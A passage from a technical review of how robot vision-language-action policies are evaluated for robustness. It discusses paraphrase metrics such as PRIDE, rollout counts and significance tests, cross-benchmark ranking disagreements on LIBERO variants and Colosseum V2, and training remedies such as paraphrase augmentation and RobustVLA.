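Researchers can also measure how much a policy's planned movement changes, without waiting to see whether the task succeeds. For two action chunks $A$ and $B$ of $H$ steps, Li and colleagues use

$$d(A,B)=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left\lVert\frac{A_h-B_h}{s}\right\rVert$$

where $s$ puts position, rotation and gripper commands on a common scale. This needs far fewer rollouts than a success rate, and it works on recorded pictures too. Watts and Cui used a similar measure for tasks they couldn't simulate, comparing the policy's gripper commands with those in expert demonstrations. Where they could check it against rollouts, it correlated with success at 0.54 within tasks, which accounts for about 29% of the variation.

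A larger change in a robot's planned actions doesn't necessarily mean more failures. Li and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Spatial scenes with an extra mug. Small crops and colour changes in the image altered the planned actions about four times as much as paraphrasing the instruction did. Yet early in the rollout, only the disagreement between actions planned under different paraphrases was related to whether the robot would fail, and the relation was weak. Given one failed rollout and one successful one, the failed one showed more disagreement about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

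A score like this can also accidentally measure the length of the rollout. A successful rollout stops early, while a failed one runs to the time limit and so has more chances to produce a large disagreement. On standard LIBERO-Spatial, the largest disagreement in a rollout seemed to separate failures from successes 84% of the time. When Li and colleagues looked only at the first five times the policy planned its actions, this fell to 48%, which is no better than guessing, though there were only 14 failures.

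### PRIDE

Success rates give a robot the same credit for handling "carefully turn on the stove" as for handling "is the range hot yet?" Kim and colleagues designed PRIDE (Paraphrase Robustness Index in Robotic Instructional DEviation) to give more credit for wordings further from the original. It combines two similarities:

$$S_K=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j\cos\bigl(e(o_i),e(p_j)\bigr),\qquad S_T=1-\frac{\mathrm{TED}(T_O,T_P)}{|T_O|+|T_P|}$$

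$S_K$ compares keywords, which are the $n$ content words $o_i$ of the original instruction and the content words $p_j$ of its paraphrase. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, its embedding $e$. The cosine between two embeddings is close to 1 when the words have similar meanings. $S_K$ matches each original word with the closest word in the paraphrase.

$S_T$ compares sentence structure. A parser draws each sentence as a tree showing which words depend on which. TED, the tree edit distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one tree into the other, and $|T|$ is the number of words in a tree. The paraphrase distance PD then gives the two similarities equal weight by default ($\alpha=0.5$):

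$$\mathrm{PD}=1-\bigl(\alpha S_K+(1-\alpha)S_T\bigr),\qquad \mathrm{PRIDE}=\begin{cases}\mathrm{PD}&\text{if the robot succeeds}\\0&\text{if it fails}\end{cases}$$

In this example, the original instruction is "put the carrot on the plate", and there are two invented paraphrases. We assume a similarity of 0.5 between "put" and "set" and 0.6 between "plate" and "dish".

| | "Gently put the carrot on the plate" | "Could you set the carrot on the dish" |
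|---|---|---|
| Keyword similarity | 1.00 | (0.5 + 1 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.70 |
| Structural similarity | 1 − 1/13 = 0.92 | 1 − 2/14 = 0.86 |
| PRIDE if the robot succeeds | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| PRIDE if it fails | 0 | 0 |

A model's PRIDE score is probably the total distance of the paraphrases it succeeded on, divided by the total distance of all the paraphrases it was tested on. Kim and colleagues report scores of up to 69.2%, which are too high to be plain averages of the distances, because even their hardest type of paraphrase has an average distance of only 0.42. If so, a robot that succeeded on only one of the two carrot paraphrases would have a success rate of 50%, but its PRIDE score would be 15% if it succeeded on the first and 85% if it succeeded on the second. VLA-Adapter has a success rate of 46.3% on LIBERO-Para but a PRIDE score of 36.1%, so it succeeded mostly on the easier wordings.

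Kim and colleagues found that types of paraphrase more distant from the original instruction had lower success rates in all seven configurations, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.88. Li and colleagues found a weaker pattern for individual sentences. Similarity to the original wording predicted OpenVLA's drops in success moderately well but did not predict π0.5's. The pattern may be weaker because their data were noisier, with about eight rollouts per sentence, or because their paraphrases kept the names of all the objects. PRIDE's distance may predict failure on LIBERO-Para largely because it rises when a paraphrase replaces an object's name.

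Individual PRIDE scores can be odd. "Turn on the range" differs from "turn on the stove" by one noun, but its structural distance is 0.38, presumably because the parser treated "on the range" as a place. The choice of equal weights also affects how models rank. If keywords get at least 90% of the weight, X-VLA overtakes the four-suite version of OpenVLA-OFT.

### Checking that a paraphrase keeps the meaning

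PRIDE can't detect a change of meaning. "Do not put the carrot on the plate" keeps every keyword and adds only two words, so its distance is 0.07, less than that of the polite request above. Researchers therefore have to filter out paraphrases that change the meaning before scoring.

Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 write about 2,000 candidate paraphrases of the instructions for the 40 LIBERO tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 compared each one with the original and rejected it if a competent robot might have to do anything differently. They also rejected any paraphrase whose embedding had a similarity below 0.55 to that of the original. Sonnet 5 rejected 115 candidates, while the similarity threshold excluded only three. One candidate that replaced careful placing with "drop" had a similarity of 0.93, so a threshold high enough to exclude it would also have excluded many good paraphrases.

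One of the researchers then checked the 240 paraphrases used in the tests, without seeing which type each belonged to, and judged that 78 of them changed the task. Kim and colleagues' judges accepted nearly every paraphrase, but their criterion was whether the robot would do the same thing in the scene shown. Li and colleagues instead asked whether a robot following one instruction exactly would also have followed the other. A vague phrase can meet the first criterion if only one object in the scene fits it.

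Removing the 78 paraphrases changed the results only a little. OpenVLA lost 35.7 points instead of 38.0 on LIBERO-Spatial, and 31.8 instead of 36.8 on LIBERO-Goal. On LIBERO-Goal, it had lost 55.8 points on the rejected paraphrases, so these flawed sentences exaggerated the problem there. One person who knew the study's hoped-for result labeled the paraphrases, and a larger panel could well reject different ones.

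Requests written by people, like those in Watts and Cui's survey, use wording that people would use, but they can still be vague. Watts and Cui's rule for ambiguous scenes works in only one direction, since they kept a comparison if the ambiguous phrase did better.

It also helps to check that the new wording reaches the policy, given the file-name fault in LIBERO-PRO, which *RageVLA* (2026) also describes.

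### Measuring reliance on the instruction

In Li and colleagues' main result, replacing the canonical instruction with one paraphrase cut OpenVLA's success on LIBERO-Spatial from 85.6% to 47.6%. They also tried a common remedy from language models, asking in several ways and going with the consensus. They queried OpenVLA with three paraphrases at every step and carried out the action closest to the other two. Success was 53.2%, not clearly better than with a single paraphrase. Averaging helps when errors are random, but the errors these paraphrases caused tended not to cancel out.

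On the same suite, a paraphrase cost OpenVLA-OFT only one point. To find out whether it understood the rewording or didn't need the instruction, Li and colleagues gave each policy the instruction for a different task and left the scene and the success check as they were. They call the part of success that disappears the language share:

$$L=\frac{S_{\text{correct}}-S_{\text{wrong}}}{S_{\text{correct}}}$$

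The table sets it beside the change in success, in points, after one paraphrase.

| Suite | OpenVLA, share | OpenVLA, change | OpenVLA-OFT, share | OpenVLA-OFT, change | π0.5, share | π0.5, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97% | −38.0 | 23% | −1.0 | 27% | −1.2 |
| Object | 99% | −15.6 | 2% | −1.6 | 67% | +1.0 |
| Goal | 100% | −36.8 | 100% | −10.4 | 100% | −7.2 |
| Long | 100% | −19.0 | 8% | −3.0 | 39% | −4.0 |

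OpenVLA-OFT kept 98% of its success on LIBERO-Object after a paraphrase, but it also kept 98% after an instruction to fetch a different object. Its high retention on that suite is therefore not evidence that it can interpret paraphrased instructions.

A fairer comparison divides the loss by the success that depended on language, estimated as $S_{\text{correct}}-S_{\text{wrong}}$. OpenVLA lost 46% of that success on LIBERO-Spatial and 48% on LIBERO-Goal. On Goal, OpenVLA-OFT lost 10% and π0.5 lost 7%, so these two follow most rewordings when the task requires language. This estimate of language-dependent success is an upper limit, because a wrong instruction can also mislead a policy that would have succeeded with no instruction. The estimate is harder to interpret on LIBERO-Long, because the robot could not have carried out any of the wrong instructions in the scenes it saw.

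The same check matters after any attempt to make a policy more robust. When Li and colleagues trained OpenVLA further on paraphrases, the 38-point loss disappeared. This would also have happened if OpenVLA had stopped using the instruction, but its language share was still 97%.

### How many rollouts are enough?

A success rate $p$ from $n$ independent rollouts has a 95% margin of roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

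With 50 rollouts and a success rate near 50%, this gives $1.96\sqrt{0.25/50}=0.139$, or about 14 points either way.

| Rollouts | Margin near 50% success | Margin near 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31 points | 19 points |
| 50 | 14 points | 8 points |
| 100 | 10 points | 6 points |
| 500 | 4 points | 3 points |

*RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark that runs ten rollouts per task, recommends at least 100 for any claim about a single task. Such numbers are hard to reach on real robots. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a team at the Toyota Research Institute settled on 50 rollouts on hardware and 200 in simulation for each combination of task, policy and condition. Comparing two success rates takes even more rollouts. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 60% and a 70% success rate requires about 356 independent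 trials of each policy.

Researchers can detect smaller effects with the same number of rollouts by pairing them, which means running both wordings from the same layouts with the same random seeds. McNemar's test then uses only the pairs whose outcomes differ. In the comparison where 56 rollouts got worse and 14 got better, a change with no effect would have produced about 35 of each, and a split this uneven is very unlikely to happen by chance. Pairing helps most when the same layouts are hard under both wordings.

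The two-proportion test that Watts and Cui used ignores pairing, even though their phrases were tested on the same layouts and seeds. A permutation test can account for pairing without a formula. Within each layout, a program randomly swaps the labels "original" and "reworded", recalculates the difference in success rate, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

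Repeating a test under identical conditions can change the result. Li and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT twice from the same 500 starting states, and 4% of the rollouts ended differently because of rounding in the graphics processor. With that much noise, the smallest effect they could reliably detect was 2.6 points.

More rollouts also can't make up for testing few tasks or phrasings. The 95% interval for OpenVLA's 38-point loss runs from 31 to 45 points if the ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks are treated as fixed, but from 22 to 53 if they are treated as a sample of possible tasks. Similarly, 500 rollouts with one paraphrase give a precise result for that paraphrase but little evidence about paraphrases in general.

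### The worst of many wordings

A good average doesn't help a user who happens to choose a bad phrase, so some researchers report the lowest success rate among a set of phrases. This number falls as the set grows, partly by chance. Suppose a policy succeeds 80% of the time whatever the wording, and researchers test 50 phrases with ten rollouts each. The chance that at least one phrase will score 50% or less is 81%. Even with 50 rollouts per phrase, the lowest score would average around 67%. A worst-case score is therefore weak evidence until someone has retested that phrase on new layouts, as Watts and Cui did with their best phrases.

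The same problem affects significance tests. Holm's correction addresses it by requiring smaller p-values as the number of comparisons grows. With $m$ tests, the smallest p-value must be below $0.05/m$, the next below $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on. For the 426 pairs that Watts and Cui tried on π0.5, the first threshold would be about 0.0001. Near 50% success, a pair would then need a gap of about 39 points, instead of 20, to be significant.

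Large benchmarks have less of this noise. For LIBERO-Plus's 10,030 variants, *ZERITH V2.5* (2026) puts the standard error of the difference between two models at about 0.7 points when both score near 40%, so a gap of more than about 1.4 points is unlikely to be chance. However, *Physical AI* cites an audit that found many reported improvements on LIBERO were not statistically significant.

### Failures that all score zero

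A robot that stands still and a robot that knocks a glass off the table both score zero. LIBERO checks only whether the goal is reached, so a robot that breaks the glass and then puts the carrot on the plate counts as a full success. These differences may matter more than a few points of success rate to someone deciding whether to have such a robot in a kitchen.

Some researchers now record how a robot fails. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) sorts a small arm's failed attempts into four types and measures how often the arm recovers from an error. The types include the repetition loop, in which the arm repeats a movement without making progress, and the state mismatch, in which the policy acts as if the task were at a different stage. Together with Kim and colleagues' comparison of gripper paths, these measures help to distinguish a misunderstood instruction from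 a clumsy grasp.

These categories describe how the robot failed at the task but leave out any damage it did. An arm stuck in a repetition loop may be moving through empty air or hitting a cupboard. A simulator already tracks every object, so it could also count the objects the robot knocked over or pushed off the table and measure how hard it hit them. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) offers a statistical method that could handle such scores. The method compares policies on measures more detailed than success or failure, and lets researchers stop testing once the evidence is strong enough.

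### Do simulated drops predict real ones?

A simulator can predict success rates well under the original conditions and still misjudge how much they drop when the input changes. If it overstates success by ten points only before the camera moves, it also overstates the drop by ten points, whereas the same error before and after the move would cancel out. To measure the drop reliably, a simulator must also closely match real success rates under changed input, as SIMPLER did for the older policies tested on it.

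Evidence for newer models is limited. The results of Srikanth and colleagues' Kinova test broadly agreed with simulation, and those of Fei and colleagues' cookie test partly disagreed, but both tests were small.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) addresses how to validly estimate real success from a few real rollouts and many simulated ones. One simple way is to run some layouts both in simulation and on the real robot, measure the average gap in success, and use it to correct the simulated success rate. To estimate in this way how much a change to the instruction or camera input lowers success, researchers would need matched real and simulated rollouts both with and without the change, because the gap may differ between those conditions.

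## How models and tasks compare

Success rates for different policies are comparable only if the policies are tested on the same tasks, with the same layouts and changes. Chen and colleagues tested seven models this way in LIBERO-MOR. They altered the camera images, the instruction, the robot's readings of its own position, the commands sent to the motors, and the scene.

They first ran each model on 40 LIBERO tasks with five random seeds per task, for 200 unaltered rollouts. They then repeated all 200 under 22 kinds of change at three strengths, applying one change at a time. This produced 13,200 altered rollouts per model and 93,800 rollouts in total across all models. Each altered rollout has an unaltered partner with the same task, seed and starting state, so both sides of the comparison include the same hard layouts. But the altered rollouts reuse the same 200 starts 66 times, so they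 provide less evidence about new layouts than 13,200 separate starts would.

The first three numeric columns show success before the changes, average success after them, and retention. The other five show retention for each group of changes.

| Model | Before | After | Kept | Vision | Language | Proprioception | Action | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0% | 62.7% | 65% | 58% | 69% | 67% | 70% | 79% |
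| TBD-VLA | 95.5% | 59.5% | 62% | 64% | 56% | 52% | 66% | 79% |
| CogACT | 94.0% | 58.3% | 62% | 61% | 59% | 60% | 61% | 79% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 95.0% | 57.4% | 60% | 60% | 58% | 56% | 59% | 76% |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0% | 49.7% | 52% | 54% | 46% | 42% | 55% | 68% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 48.6% | 53% | 51% | 49% | 45% | 59% | 67% |
| UniVLA | 79.0% | 39.7% | 50% | 39% | 58% | 56% | 57% | 70% |

CogACT and AVA-VLA differ by one point, or two rollouts in 200, before the changes and by almost nine points afterward. UniVLA is weakest on images, while AVA-VLA is weakest on proprioception and language.

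### A loss that comes with every change

The losses seem too large for such mild changes to the image. Saving the camera image as a JPEG at quality 90 makes almost no visible difference, yet π0.5 succeeded in only 74.5% of rollouts with this compression, compared with 97.0% without it. GR00T N1.7's success rate fell from 95.0% to 61.5% with the same compression.

π0.5's scores for 13 of the 22 changes at their mildest lie between 71% and 76%. These 13 include a slightly brighter light, a few dropped motor commands, one extra object on the table and a mild paraphrase. It is hard to see why such different changes would each cost 21 to 26 points. Adding five extra objects brought π0.5 back up to 93.0%, although clutter should make a task harder.

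The altered rollouts probably also differ from the unaltered ones in some way unrelated to the named change. Running the same code with every change set to zero would test this. If π0.5's real baseline success rate were about 74%, it would have kept about 85% of its success instead of 65%.

Other tests also suggest that mild changes reduce success only slightly. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five strengths of change to 11 features of the robot's hardware and set-up, such as the camera mount and table height. For the eight models they ran on all four LIBERO suites, average success fell from 93.2% to 91.4% at the mildest strength, 76.7% at the middle one and 50.9% at the strongest.

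LIBERO-MOR is therefore more reliable for comparing different strengths of the same change, or different models under the same change, than for measuring how much a change reduces success.

### What the averages hide

Under motion blur, retention across the seven models averages 46% but ranges from 2% to 69%. The table shows how differently success can respond as a change gets stronger.

| Change | Model | Mild | Medium | Strong |
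|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | TBD-VLA | 65.5% | 66.5% | 64.5% |
| Motion blur | π0.5 | 65.0% | 34.5% | 0.5% |
| Motion blur | UniVLA | 4.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Delayed commands | π0.5 | 72.5% | 63.5% | 35.0% |
| Typing errors | π0.5 | 71.5% | 64.5% | 57.5% |
| Typing errors | TBD-VLA | 62.0% | 44.0% | 24.5% |
| Extra clause in the instruction | π0.5 | 69.0% | 68.5% | 71.0% |
| Extra clause in the instruction | OpenVLA-OFT | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

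The blur is 5, 9 or 15 pixels long. TBD-VLA's retention stays near 68% at all three lengths, unlike π0.5's. UniVLA collapses even at 5 pixels, so only a test with less blur could show how much it tolerates. These differences may come partly from the software that prepares the images, which is different for each model.

The success rates of all seven models fell steadily as command delays grew. A gradual decline like π0.5's is useful to an engineer, who can estimate from it how much delay the robot tolerates.

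Typing errors also lowered scores mostly at the higher strengths. At the mild setting, each character had a 3% chance of being wrong, or about one error in "put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet". π0.5 and TBD-VLA scored within a few points of their results under mild image compression, so a single typo had little effect on average. At the strong setting, the same sentence would contain about ten errors.

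Removing details such as colours and locations from an instruction can make it ambiguous. This hurt TBD-VLA, GR00T N1.7 and UniVLA much more than paraphrasing did. TBD-VLA succeeded in about 39% of rollouts with details removed and 67% of those with paraphrased instructions. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in about 60% of both, perhaps because it often infers the task from the scene rather than the instruction.

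#### One extra clause

OpenVLA-OFT kept about two thirds of its success after paraphrasing, typing errors or missing details, but only 0.4% when Chen and colleagues added distracting clauses to the original instruction. AVA-VLA kept 1.4%, and the other five models did much better. Someone choosing a robot by its average score could easily miss this failure, because the average covers 22 changes. Leaving this change out would raise OpenVLA-OFT's average from 48.6% to only 50.9%.

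OpenVLA-OFT may have failed everywhere because the extra text disrupted how the software formats the instruction, which is one of the possibilities that Chen and colleagues suggest checking. Distraction is an unlikely cause, because the model makes little use of the instruction on most LIBERO suites and the stray labels in LIBERO-Plus hardly affected it.

#### Hidden objects and noisy readings

Occlusion, in which a solid shape covers 10%, 20% or 40% of the image, was the most harmful change on average. The models kept 33% of their success, with a range of 23% to 44%. In some of these rollouts, the policy may lack the information it needs, since the shape can cover the object it has to find.

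Noise in the gripper's reported position came next, at 39%. This conflicts with another result in the same benchmark, in which UniVLA did just as well when it lost all its proprioceptive readings (55.0%) as when it lost a tenth of them (51.5%). UniVLA evidently doesn't need those readings, yet noise in the gripper's position cut its success rate from 47.0% at the mild setting to 11.0% at the strong one. The results for GR00T N1.7 contain the same contradiction.

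Cui and colleagues offer a possible explanation. In their tests, noise with a spread of 1 cm, the middle strength, did no measurable harm when added to the position reported to the policy. When they added noise with a spread of 2 cm to the position used by the arm's own controller, OpenVLA-OFT's success on LIBERO-Spatial fell from 96.0% to 47.0%. If the noise in LIBERO-MOR also reached the controller, it would have disturbed the movement itself, so the damage would not show that the policies rely on their joint readings.

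### Do benchmarks rank models the same way?

*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) ran six released models on three existing benchmarks. Two of them, FastWAM and Cosmos Policy, are world-action models, which learn from video how a scene changes and use this to choose actions. The LIBERO-Plus column leaves out that benchmark's language changes.

| Model | Status | Unaltered LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | LIBERO-Para |
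|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Faithful to the protocol | 96.5% | 85.3% | 71.3% |
| Cosmos Policy | Awaiting verification | 97.6% | 80.5% | 70.5% |
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | Near-reproduction | 97.9% | 78.8% | 82.2% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Faithful to the protocol | 97.9% | 75.1% | 74.3% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | Awaiting verification | 98.1% | 73.9% | 75.7% |
| FastWAM | Faithful to the protocol | 96.6% | 70.7% | 51.2% |

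π0.5 leads on LIBERO-Plus but is fourth on LIBERO-Para, where UnifoLM-VLA-0 leads. Wang and colleagues treat three of the six rows as provisional because those runs departed from the official procedure or still need checking. Among the other three models, π0.5 beats GR00T N1.7 by ten points on LIBERO-Plus and loses to it by three on LIBERO-Para.

To compare the rankings, Wang and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation:

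$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $d$ is the difference between a model's ranks on two tests and $n$ is the number of models. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give values around 0. Between LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-Para, the squared differences add up to 32, so $\rho=1-192/210=0.09$. The correlation was −0.37 between unaltered LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus, and 0.77 between unaltered LIBERO and LIBERO-Para. With six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so these figures don't establish a general rule, but they do show that ranking models on one test can't replace running them on the other.

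#### Two tests of language

The six models averaged 84.3% on the reworded instructions in LIBERO-Plus and 70.9% on those in LIBERO-Para. Cosmos Policy ranked second on the LIBERO-Plus instructions and fifth on LIBERO-Para.

Much of the gap may come from the scenes. LIBERO-Para uses only LIBERO-Goal, while LIBERO-Plus rewords instructions in all four suites, including three in which the scene often identifies the task. Separate results for each suite would show how much of the gap this explains.

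#### When two tests of one model disagree

In a repeat test on LIBERO-Para, π0.5 scored 71.3%, almost identical to the 71.4% that the benchmark's developers reported. FastWAM scored about 70% over all seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus according to Wang and colleagues' figures, but *Faster-WAM* (2026) reports the equivalent of 51.5%. The table with that result also repeats π0's old camera score of 13.8%, which came from instructions with stray labels. FastWAM's lower score may have a similar cause, or the two tests may have used different copies of the model.

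Results for blur also conflict. In LIBERO-MOR, π0.5 failed every rollout when defocus had a standard deviation of 4 pixels. LIBERO-Plus includes defocus of up to 10 pixels, yet π0.5 averaged 87% success over its blurred and veiled images in Wang and colleagues' tests. The results could differ because the software adds blur at different resolutions, or because a sharp wrist-camera image helped in only one of the tests.

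#### Few tasks, uncertain ranks

Cui and colleagues checked how much a ranking depends on the choice of tasks. For each suite, they drew ten tasks from the original ten, allowing repeats, and ranked the models again. They did this 5,000 times. At the middle strength of change, π0.5 came first in at least 99% of the draws on the Spatial, Object and Goal suites. On LIBERO-Long, it came first in only 65%, and their tests did not show a clear difference between it and five other models.

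Counting every rollout as independent gave a 95% interval of 76.5% to 76.9% for the models' average success. Treating the tasks as the sample widened it to 74.2% to 78.9%. With the wider interval, the gap of about two points between TBD-VLA and GR00T N1.7 in LIBERO-MOR is too small to rank one above the other.

### Four ways to spoil an instruction

Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum V2*, worked outside LIBERO. Their benchmark has 28 tasks in a different simulator, ManiSkill, and 12 of the tasks need two arms. They trained π0.5 and a much smaller policy, ACT, on 100 demonstrations per task, then gave each policy four kinds of changed instruction. These are the relative losses for π0.5 on the two-arm tasks:

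| Instruction | Share of success lost |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 63.6% |
| None | 72.2% |
| Instruction for another task | 87.8% |
| Random English words | 91.2% |

A paraphrased instruction was only slightly better than no instruction. Paraphrasing lowered performance about seven-eighths as much as removing the instruction did.

Giving the robot another task's instruction hurt performance more than giving it no instruction, probably because the robot sometimes attempted the wrong task. Random words hardly name a task, so their effect looks more like a reaction to unfamiliar input. Morgan and colleagues interpret the whole sequence of results this way, with performance declining steadily as the instruction moves further from the training data.

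ACT's performance barely dropped under any of the four conditions, which suggests that it ignores the instruction. It could complete the tasks anyway because the scene alone evidently identifies nearly every task in the benchmark. π0.5 had the same scenes but still came to depend on the exact wording of the instruction, so a scene with one obvious task doesn't always lead a model to rely on vision alone.

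The size of π0.5's losses may not apply to better-trained policies. Across all the two-arm tasks, π0.5 succeeded in only 12.6% of rollouts with unaltered input, while ACT succeeded in 44.5%. Morgan and colleagues averaged the losses only over tasks with at least 10% success.

ACT dropped about 29 points under changes to colours, textures, lighting and the camera, while π0.5 dropped between 8 and 10. Morgan and colleagues attribute π0.5's smaller drop to its larger image encoder and its pretraining on web images. But at least on the two-arm tasks, some of the difference arises because π0.5 started lower and had fewer points to lose.

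### Several changes at once

Morgan and colleagues kept the original benchmark's condition that applies all the changes together. *The Colosseum* (2024), which tested five older policies, reported losses of 30% to 50% from one kind of change and 75% from several at once.

In *VLA-GAUGE*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) found a similar decline in 12 newer models. They sorted changes into three categories: the look of the image, the spatial layout and the robot's movements. The average robustness score fell from 16.5 for the combinations they selected within one category to 2.9 for those spanning all three. No model scored highest on all three combinations in the main comparison. The models solved only 22.3% of the tasks even without these changes, so low scores were to be expected and small differences between models mean little.

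These averages don't show whether the changes make each other worse, because success would also fall if each change did harm independently. Fei and colleagues found that pairs of changes did extra harm, but only in OpenVLA-OFT.

### Which tasks suffer most?

#### One possible goal or several

Rewording an instruction usually hurts most when the policy needs the instruction to choose between tasks. On LIBERO, this is mainly the case in the Goal suite, where paraphrases hurt both OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 more than in the other suites. The original OpenVLA is an exception, and so is π0.5 in Colosseum V2. These exceptions suggest that a model's training can matter as much as the number of tasks its scene allows.

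#### One step or an ordered sequence

Longer tasks give a camera error more chances to cause a failure. In LIBERO-RIG, all eight models that ran on every suite scored 5 to 18 points lower on LIBERO-Long than on the other three suites at the middle strength. Some of that gap exists before any change. Wang and colleagues' copy of π0.5 scored 91.4% on unaltered LIBERO-Long and about 98% on the other suites.

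Task length has a less consistent effect on sensitivity to wording. Paraphrases reduced π0.5's performance less on LIBERO-Long than on LIBERO-Goal, probably because most of the long tasks have their own scene. Rewording did greatly reduce performance on VIMA's ordered task, but the instruction for that task also had to specify the order of the containers. A long task is therefore likely to be sensitive to wording when its steps can't be guessed from the scene.

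Coordinating two arms may add to the difficulty. When Morgan and colleagues randomised the objects' starting positions, π0.5 lost 12.9% of its success on one-arm tasks and 51.4% on two-arm tasks. The two sets of tasks also differ in how the policy controls the joints, so the extra arm may not fully explain the gap.

#### Familiar or new objects

Xiao and colleagues wrote new tasks for models trained on LIBERO. Some tasks stayed within the kinds of object, layout and instruction that LIBERO covers, and others went beyond them. The models averaged 32.9% success on the familiar tasks and 7.2% on the unfamiliar ones. On unfamiliar tasks that combine several skills, they averaged 2.8%, and nine of the 12 models scored zero. SimpleVLA-RL, which reportedly succeeds 99.1% of the time on LIBERO, averaged 8.0% over the whole new benchmark.

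These figures measure how well the models do new tasks, not how they react when the input changes and the task stays the same. A policy that fails an unfamiliar task with the standard wording can't do much worse with a paraphrase, so low sensitivity on new objects can mean that it couldn't do the task in the first place. That may be one reason why convoluted requests hurt π0.5 much more on the LIBERO tasks it was fine-tuned on than on the others.

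### How much of this rests on LIBERO

One of the better supported patterns is that moving the camera greatly reduces success. Wang and colleagues' six models averaged 58% success with a changed camera, 60% with a changed starting pose and 95% with changed lighting. In LIBERO-RIG, remounting the camera about 20° around the workspace and a fifth nearer or further away cut average success from 93.2% to 44.8%, the lowest of the 11 changes at that strength. High success on unaltered tasks also did not predict success under changed input in LIBERO-MOR, IndustrialVLA-Bench and Colosseum V2.

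But these tests are only partly independent. LIBERO-MOR, LIBERO-Plus, LIBERO-RIG and IndustrialVLA-Bench all start from the same 40 tasks with the same simulated Franka arm, and LIBERO-Para uses ten of those tasks. Most of the models also learned the tasks from the same narrow set of demonstrations, so a weakness caused by those demonstrations would appear in all these benchmarks.

The ranking of visual changes by harm differs between studies. For the older policies in *The Colosseum*, the most harmful changes were extra objects, a new colour for the target object, and lighting. But lighting was among the least harmful changes in LIBERO-Plus, and extra objects did the least damage in LIBERO-MOR. The policies and the simulator both differ, so it is unclear which explains the different rankings.

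Other findings each rest on a single study. Only LIBERO-MOR reports that OpenVLA-OFT's performance collapses when the instruction gains one extra clause, and that strong motion blur doesn't affect TBD-VLA. The ranking of instruction changes by harm, from paraphrases to random words, comes from one policy in Colosseum V2. Two teams found that changing the object's name hurts performance more than changing the verb, but both used LIBERO scenes.

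Morgan and colleagues repeated five of their one-arm tasks on a real robot, with 20 trials per task under each of seven conditions. Simulated success accounted for about half the variation in real success. Retention matched better, differing by an average of 12.3 points between simulation and hardware. They tested only ACT on the real robot, and the only language condition was a missing instruction, so the experiment supports the simulator's results for visual changes but can't confirm those for paraphrases.

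## Ways to reduce sensitivity

The simplest remedy is to train the policy on the kinds of variation that will occur in use. Other methods change how the policy uses its instruction, have a separate planner interpret the instruction, or reword it before the policy receives it. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from simulation, and some developers tested their method mainly on the changes it was designed to handle.

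### More wordings in the training data

Paraphrase augmentation adds alternative wordings of the instruction to existing demonstrations. For example, a language model writes six alternatives to "put carrot on plate", and training pairs the same recorded movement with any of the seven sentences. This requires another round of fine-tuning and some filtering to remove paraphrases that change the task, but no new robot time.

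Watts and Cui estimate that augmentation improved π0's success on natural requests by 20% in relative terms, and in Li and colleagues' tests it removed OpenVLA's 38-point loss. But the same augmented π0 still had swings of up to 61 points from a single edit, so particular words can still cause failures even when the average recovers. Augmentation also doesn't remove the vision shortcut.

### Training on the most harmful changes

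*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) extended this kind of training to images and motor commands. The method alters the picture or the instruction in a demonstration and penalises the policy if its action departs from the demonstrated one.

With many possible changes, training has to divide its time between them. RobustVLA treats this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must decide which of several slot machines to play. At each training step it picks the change $k$ with the highest value of

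$$r_k+\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_k}}$$

Here $r_k$ is how much change $k$ raises the policy's training error, on a standardised scale, $n$ is the number of steps so far, and $n_k$ is the number of those steps that used change $k$. With $\alpha=1$, after 1,000 steps the square root is 0.83 for a change used ten times and 0.13 for one used 400 times. Training therefore concentrates on the harmful changes but keeps returning to those it has rarely used, in case they have become harmful.

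RobustVLA also prepares the policy for errors in its own output. It searches for the small change to the demonstrated action that most increases the training error, then trains on both the changed action and the original. The table gives success rates on LIBERO.

| Change | π0 | π0 with RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Dead pixels | 20.8% | 93.8% |
| Noise in the image | 51.4% | 93.8% |
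| Image rotated by up to 20° | 73.3% | 94.4% |
| Image shifted by up to 15% | 74.6% | 92.7% |
| Synonyms | 78.7% | 91.3% |
| Changed sentence structure | 84.7% | 93.9% |
| Irrelevant text and typing errors | 79.2% | 80.2% |
| Constant error in motor commands | 23.0% | 42.3% |
| Average of all 17 changes | 62.6% | 76.6% |

The paper's method improves on the unmodified models by 14.0 points for π0 and 13.2 for OpenVLA. The paper's headline gains, 12.6 and 10.4 points, are measured against BYOVLA, a rival method that edits the camera image while the robot runs.

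Nearly half of the gain on π0 comes from dead pixels and image noise. The average gain over the other 15 changes is about 8 points. The dead-pixel test corrupts a tenth of the picture, which only a very bad camera would do. The gain was only one point for typing errors and irrelevant text, which are much more likely to occur in use.

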